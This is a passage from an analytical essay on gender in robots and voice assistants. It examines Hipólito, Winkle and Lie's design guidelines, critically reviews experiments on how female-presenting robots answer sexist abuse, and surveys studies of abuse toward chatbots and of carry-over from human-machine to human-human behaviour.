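Norm-breaking could mean a gentle male voice, or a female voice that is firm about doses and does not apologise for nagging. The conclusion of the article's January preprint raised both possibilities, with a masculine robot that promotes the idea of men in care work and a feminine robot in a position of authority on knowledge. Either voice would show the man who depends on the device an exception to the stereotype, but he did not ask to help change society's norms, and by Winkle's test his safety should come first.

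The best design would probably let the user choose a voice at the start, with none selected in advance, and use the same firm, polite script for every voice. If he chose a woman's voice, its replies would still not be submissive when he swore at it. Much of the stereotype comes from the script, which the company can control more easily than what he associates with the voice.

### What the article recommends

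The published article ends with six proposals for robots. None of them depends on radical enactivism.

| Proposal | Detail | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Gender-neutral designs | Let users choose a non-binary or gender-fluid voice | People can perceive a machine as neither male nor female |
| Avoid stereotypes | Give a care robot a neutral voice and appearance | Machines affect who people think should do care work |
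| Diverse design teams | Include queer and non-binary people | They notice problems that others miss |
| Feedback from users | Give priority to queer and non-binary users | Designers cannot foresee every problem |
| Gender-inclusive language | Use "they" instead of "he" or "she" | Wording affects who feels included |
| Diversity in robotics | Encourage people of all genders to enter the field | Who designs a robot affects the design |

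Three of the proposals concern people rather than machines, and they are sensible however a designer treats the robot's gender. The advice on language is less clear, because Hipólito and colleagues do not say whether "they" refers to the user or the robot. "They" is a considerate default for a user whose gender is unknown, but for the robot, "it" would be just as neutral and would not suggest a person.

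The design proposals favor removing gender over Winkle's approach of breaking gender norms. Even the advice to challenge traditional roles uses a gender-neutral care robot as its example. Such a robot avoids adding another female carer but doesn't present users with a male one. If people expect carers to be women, as Pinelli, Sarda and Bry's results suggest, many users may hear the neutral robot as a woman.

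The January preprint was closer to Winkle's position. In a guideline headed "Mentor for behaviour that challenges norms", Hipólito and colleagues warned against overly aggressive or submissive machines and preferred a robot that is "more collaborative and equal". In another, they suggested "gender revert techniques", without explaining them, to keep a robot from reinforcing gender roles. However, they also asked for machines with no gendered hairstyle, clothing or behaviour, so they had not settled the question then either. In a second list, mostly for the public and the research community, they recommended supporting AI made by women and other marginalised groups, learning to analyse AI from a feminist perspective, and seeking gender balance in special issues and research funding.

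The published version dropped the guideline on norm-challenging behavior and put much more emphasis on queer and non-binary people. Winkle's section gained a passage on "queer robotics", a field that examines how robots could challenge ideas of gender and sexuality. This addition may explain the change.

The two approaches are compatible if designers apply them to different machines. A delivery robot or a vacuum cleaner needs no face or name, so its makers can leave gender cues out. Perugia and Lisy similarly recommend less human-like robots for stereotyped tasks or, where a robot has to look human, the cues that provoke the least stereotyping. A talking head like Furhat will have a gender for most people, but its makers can choose how it behaves. The same is true of voice assistants, since a voice suggests a gender even without a body.

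### Do the guidelines need enactivism?

For AI in general, Hipólito, Winkle and Lie recommend diverse data, regular audits of algorithms, inclusive teams, tests for bias during development, and systems that can explain their decisions. They group these under the abstract's four principles, or "vectors" of ethics, which include fairness and transparency. This is standard advice on responsible AI. A developer who thinks of the mind as a computer has the same reasons to follow it, because a hiring system that wrongly rejects women is unfair on any theory of cognition. The vectors also have little to do with the article's main example. Siri's old reply to insults was transparent, and auditing its training data would not have found the problem, because people wrote the reply.

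The January preprint's first guideline, to study the setting in which people will use a machine, comes closer to the article's philosophy. If gender norms consist largely of habits, designers should watch what users do at home over several weeks, such as whether they interrupt a female voice more often or start giving orders in a sharper tone. Most of the experiments on robots' gender instead measure what people say about a picture, a video or a short meeting. Perugia and Lisy call for longer studies and for tests of whether stereotyping robots affects how people treat each other. A guideline calling for such research would have followed more directly from enactivism than any in the published lists.

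### How companies present their assistants

Around 2019, some 70 percent of voice assistants offered only a female voice, according to figures that Mooshammer and Etzrodt cite. The largest companies have since moved toward letting users choose. In 2021 Apple stopped giving English-speaking users a female Siri by default and began asking them to pick a voice during set-up. It added a gender-neutral option in 2022. Amazon gave Alexa a male-sounding voice in 2021 but kept the female one as the default.

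The chatbots that followed mostly avoid women's names. The names ChatGPT and Gemini have no obvious gender, and Claude is usually a man's name in English. In 2025 their makers each offered several voices, with names such as Breeze and Maple (OpenAI), Vega and Orion (Google), or Buttery and Mellow (Anthropic). The voices still tend to sound male or female. OpenAI withdrew one of its female voices, Sky, in May 2024 after Scarlett Johansson, who had voiced a man's artificial girlfriend in the film *Her*, complained that it resembled her own voice.

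Other products have gone the opposite way. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI added Ani, an animated young woman in a short black dress who flirts with users, to its chatbot Grok. Ani is much closer to the "smart wife" than Siri was.

Letting users choose the gender avoids imposing a stereotype on everyone, and the article's proposal for a customisable voice relies on this choice. But it leaves the decision to people whose expectations already follow the norms that Hipólito, Winkle and Lie want to change. Someone who enjoys ordering a woman about can select a female voice, and the company still decides how that voice responds.

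## Do machines that break gender norms change what people think?

People may accept a machine that breaks gender norms without changing the norms they apply to each other. A viewer can admire a robot that answers back and still think about women as they did before. Winkle's experiments tested for both acceptance and a change in attitudes, and produced much stronger evidence of acceptance.

### The classroom experiment

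In a study by Winkle, Melsión and colleagues (2021), *Boosting Robot Credibility and Challenging Gender Norms in Responding to Abusive Behaviour*, 311 pupils aged 10 to 15 at a Swedish school watched a video of Sara, a Furhat robot with a woman's face, voice and name. Sara tells two young people about robotics at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology. It says women make up less than 30 percent of the people working with robots there, and adds one of the university's slogans, "the future is too important to be left to men". The young man in the video then insults the robot. In the version for pupils of 13 and over, he swears at it and says girls should be in the kitchen. In the version for younger pupils, he calls its speech stupid and doesn't mention girls.

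Each pupil saw one of three replies. In one, Sara declined to respond, using a line that Siri used at the time to answer insults. In another, it argued that gender-balanced teams make better robots. In the third, it called the young man an idiot ("stupid" for younger pupils) and said it would not want to work with him anyway.

Girls found the robot most credible when it argued and least credible when it declined to respond, on all three parts of the credibility score (expertise, trustworthiness and goodwill). Boys' ratings did not differ between the replies. The reply also did not affect how good pupils thought Sara would be at interesting young people in robotics.

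After the insulting reply, girls agreed more strongly that it is important to encourage girls to study computing (2.57 before and 2.89 after, on a scale from 0 to 4), but their own interest in learning about robotics fell from 2.42 to 2.00. Winkle and colleagues suggest that the girls may have seen Sara as an authority figure humiliating a pupil, and imagined themselves in his place. Boys' interest fell from 2.56 to 2.20 after the argument, but it fell almost as much after the refusal, so the argument was probably not the cause, and the researchers suspect boredom instead.

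The evidence that the robot changed anyone's view of girls' abilities comes from 41 boys. Their average agreement that girls find computing harder than boys do fell from 1.66 before they watched the arguing robot to 1.41 afterwards. If the video had no effect, a change at least this large would occur by chance about 2 percent of the time (p = 0.023). But the researchers made at least 24 before-and-after comparisons, covering four statements, two genders and three replies, and reported no correction for making so many. At the usual 5 percent threshold, about one of the 24 would look significant by chance even if the videos had no effect.

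They also did not report testing whether the boys' agreement fell more after the argument than after the other replies. The fall could therefore have come from the recruitment talk, which every pupil heard, or from answering the same question twice. Sara's argument was about the quality of mixed teams, not whether girls find computing hard.

### The replication in three countries

A year later, in *Norm-Breaking Responses to Sexist Abuse*, Winkle, Jackson and colleagues showed the video to 225 adults at universities (66 in the United States, 77 in Japan and 82 in Sweden). All heard the line about the kitchen. They found the robot more credible when it gave a reason than when it declined to respond. The data were about eight times as likely if the two replies differ in credibility as if they do not (a Bayes factor of 7.9), which researchers usually regard as moderate evidence. The advantage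 did not seem to depend on the viewer's gender or country.

In their discussion, Winkle and colleagues say that the reasoned reply also beat the insulting one. Their own analysis of that comparison was inconclusive.

None of the replies meaningfully changed what the adults thought about girls and computing. The researchers suggest that children change their minds more easily than adults, but a chance result among the 41 boys would explain the difference equally well.

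The adults also chose the kind of reply they thought a robot should give. Some of the options came from research in Korea by Hyojin Chin and colleagues on which replies make abusive users feel guilty. Chin's team recommended empathy, but their empathetic agents nearly always apologized too. Winkle and colleagues objected that a female-presenting machine that apologizes for being abused repeats the stereotype. About 60 percent of the participants in Winkle's study chose empathy without an apology. The share ranged from 43 percent of the Japanese men to 82 percent of the American women. No woman in Sweden or the United States wanted the robot to apologize, but about a quarter of the Japanese participants did.

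This poll does not show that people want a norm-breaking robot. Its options did not include a reasoned reply like Sara's. Its example of unapologetic empathy began "I understand why you might feel that way" and then said that the robot was trying to help. A robot that replies this way doesn't object to the sexism, and a patient, understanding female robot is close to the stereotype that Winkle wants to challenge.

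### How the article reports these results

In Winkle's section of the 2023 article, Hipólito and colleagues overstate the findings of the 2021 experiment. They write that it showed breaking gender norms can make a robot more credible "regardless of gender", but in the next paragraph they correctly report the effect for girls only.

They also write that the finding was replicated regardless of viewers' existing gender biases, but the credibility analysis compared viewers by gender and country, not by how biased they were. They don't mention that the pupils became less interested in robotics, although Sara's job in the video was to recruit them. They are more careful about changes in bias, calling the evidence from the boys "limited" and reporting that the result did not recur in adults.

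### Breaking a norm or giving a reason?

The biggest weakness of both experiments is that every participant saw a female-presenting robot. A male-presenting one might have gained just as much credibility by arguing, which would mean the gain came from giving a reason, not from breaking a gender norm.

Two details make this explanation plausible. The 2021 credibility questionnaire covered whether the robot seemed intelligent and would "stand up for me", and a robot that declines to respond shows little sign of either. The insulting reply also broke the norm of female politeness more openly than the reply that gave an argument, yet the girls found the insult less credible.

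To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give male- and female-presenting robots the same set of replies to sexist abuse. If arguing helped the female robot more than the male one, breaking the norm would be part of the reason. Two other experiments varied the robot's gender, but neither made this comparison.

In *Exploring the Role of Gender in Perceptions of Robotic Noncompliance*, Jackson, Williams and Smith (2020) showed 118 American adults videos of a small Nao robot, named Bob or Alice, teaching two people to play Battleship. When one player leaves the room, the other asks the robot either to give a hint or to check the absent player's wallet for money. The robot answers with a mild question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me to do that?") or a rebuke.

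Men liked Bob more after the robot gave a rebuke, and liked Alice less. This fits the idea that people judge a female robot more harshly for being assertive, though the direct comparisons between pairs of conditions were not significant. Women tended instead to prefer a robot that refused someone of its own gender. Viewers found the rebuke too harsh for the request for a hint, and the mild question not harsh enough for the request about the wallet; this was the clearest result, and it was unrelated to gender. Neither request was sexist, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about replies to sexist abuse.

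Galatolo, Melsión and colleagues (2022), in *The Right (Wo)Man for the Job?*, studied a subject closer to Winkle's. They showed about 350 adults a Furhat robot, presented as male or female, disagreeing with a skeptical man or woman. The skeptic claimed either that women are probably worse at science and technology or that men are probably worse at childcare, and the robot always gave reasons in reply.

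The robot's gender made no difference to its credibility before the disagreement. Afterwards, viewers found the female robot slightly less credible than the male one when it defended women in science, a result at the threshold of significance (p = 0.050). Viewers also thought robots like the male one could have more impact on society, mainly when they had seen it talk to a woman.

Hipólito and colleagues take this to mean that male-presenting robots may have more "persuasive potential". But viewers were guessing how a robot would influence other people, and neither robot changed the viewers' own answers about gender, so the experiment gives no evidence that the male one persuades better. People who saw less need to encourage women into science or men into childcare found the robot somewhat less credible after the disagreement, which suggests that such robots may be least credible to the people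 whose views they are meant to change.

| Experiment | Robot's gender | Robot's reply | Change in viewers' gender bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winkle and colleagues, 2021 | Female only | Refusal, argument or insult | Small fall among boys after the argument |
| Winkle and colleagues, 2022 | Female only | Refusal, argument or insult | No meaningful change |
| Jackson and colleagues | Male or female | Mild or harsh refusal | Not measured |
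| Galatolo and colleagues | Male or female | Argument only | No change |

### From onlookers to users

In all four experiments, participants watched videos of other people with a robot, so the experiments could not test what people do after a machine answers their own insults. Onlookers are still worth studying, because a robot in a classroom or a shop has an audience. Their reactions to abuse may also depend on gender. Garcia Goo, Winkle and colleagues (2023) showed 417 people a video of someone physically abusing either a person or a Nao robot, and found that viewers' distress varied with the victim's gender cues and with their own hostile sexism.

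Companies rarely release users' conversations with assistants, but researchers can sometimes measure how common abuse is. Li, Soylu and Manning (2021), in *Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents' Response Strategies against Offensive Users*, had access to real conversations because they had built a chatbot for a competition on Amazon's Alexa. They report that more than 10 percent of the conversations with one competition chatbot contained something offensive. Lima and Morisseau (2025), in *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?*, therefore go too far when they argue that nobody can measure how common abuse is because companies rarely release the conversations. They also argue that some of the abuse may be playful.

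Over three months in 2020, they tested different replies in 13,276 conversations with offensive users. More than half of the offensive remarks were sexual.

| Chatbot's reply | Conversations with another offensive remark |
|---|---|
| Asks why the user said that | 95% |
| Politely declines to discuss it | 92% |
| Politely declines and changes the subject | 47% |
| Rebukes the user and changes the subject | 47% |
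| Empathizes, apologizes and changes the subject | 43% |

Changing the subject, for instance by asking about the user's favorite musician, halved the rate of repeated abuse. Adding a rebuke made no difference. Li and colleagues did not test a rebuke on its own or a reasoned argument like Sara's, so their results don't rule out that arguing works. They also show that a reply can look good to raters and still do little to stop abuse. When Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019) asked crowd workers to judge assistants' replies to abuse, polite refusal scored well with all groups.

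A designer may therefore have to choose between ending the abuse and challenging it. Li and colleagues themselves warn that if a female-voiced assistant just changes the subject, users may learn that such remarks have no consequences.

Assistants' standard replies have become more assertive since 2017, and some campaigns have gone further. In 2022 Unilever's beauty brand Lux released an add-on that made Alexa and Google Assistant answer insults with insults. In March 2024 Amazon's Italian branch and the charity ActionAid released one that makes Alexa explain why a remark is sexist and give figures on the harm verbal abuse does to women. The two add-ons' replies roughly match the insulting and arguing replies in Winkle's experiments. But users have to install such add-ons themselves, and people who enjoy abusing an assistant are unlikely to.

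Lima and Morisseau expect such replies to backfire, because people who feel controlled by a machine may defend their freedom by doing more of what it criticizes. They cite an experiment in which 1,486 Chinese students reacted badly to overtly positive portrayals of gender. But in the 2022 replication, almost all the comments adults wrote about Sara's reasoned reply were positive. However, Sara was correcting somebody else, and people may react differently when a machine corrects them.

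### Do habits formed with machines carry over to people?

*Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants* (2023) repeats the common criticism that default female voices invite abuse and reinforce women's submissive role. This criticism combines two claims: people treat a machine worse because it seems female, and they then treat women worse too.

In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (2024), Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri tested something close to the first claim. They had 402 people play the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players do well if both cooperate but each can gain more by betraying a cooperative partner. Labels described the partner as a human or an AI, and as male, female, non-binary or without a gender. Participants also predicted what the partner would do, so the researchers could distinguish exploitation (betraying a partner one expects to cooperate) from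 distrust.

People cooperated most with partners labelled female (59 percent of the time) and least with those labelled male (40 percent). They also exploited female-labelled partners more often, in about 20 percent of all decisions, compared with 11 percent for male-labelled partners. When people refused to cooperate, exploitation was a more common motive with female-labelled AI than with any other kind of partner. So a female label made people expect cooperation, which most of them returned and some exploited, but it did not make them treat a machine worse overall.

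On the second claim, *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* describes two ways that behavior toward machines could affect people. Shouting at a chatbot might let someone vent and be calmer with others, or it might be practice for shouting at people. According to the paper, practice is more likely on the evidence so far.

The two most relevant experiments are in Harrell and Traeger's *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (2025). In them, 4,171 Americans played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with a partner they believed to be either a bot or a human, and then played with a new, real person. In the first experiment, the odds of cooperating with the new person were about half as high among participants who believed their first partner was a bot as among those who believed it was a human.

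People also cooperated more with the new person if their first partner had played "tit for tat", returning cooperation for cooperation and betrayal for betrayal, than if it had chosen at random. A partner that always cooperated helped too, but apparently less, though the estimates for the two strategies overlap. The tit-for-tat result suggests that a machine that retaliates need not make people less cooperative with others. This is relevant to the debate about submissive assistants, although the game had nothing to do with gender.

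Interacting with machines can also affect how people judge each other. In *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots*, Tey, Mazar and colleagues (2024) report two experiments with 1,261 people. Participants rated another person's work more negatively after interacting with an AI than after interacting with a supposed human.

These results weaken Lima and Morisseau's objection that there is little evidence that people carry their behavior toward assistants into real life, though the objection still holds for sexist abuse. Lima and Morisseau cite a study in which people who were abusive toward robots were also more abusive in their tweets generally, but its researchers attributed this to existing antisocial tendencies. To test whether the machine makes a difference, researchers could randomly assign people to live with a submissive or a defiant female-voiced assistant for several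 months, then compare how the two groups treat women.
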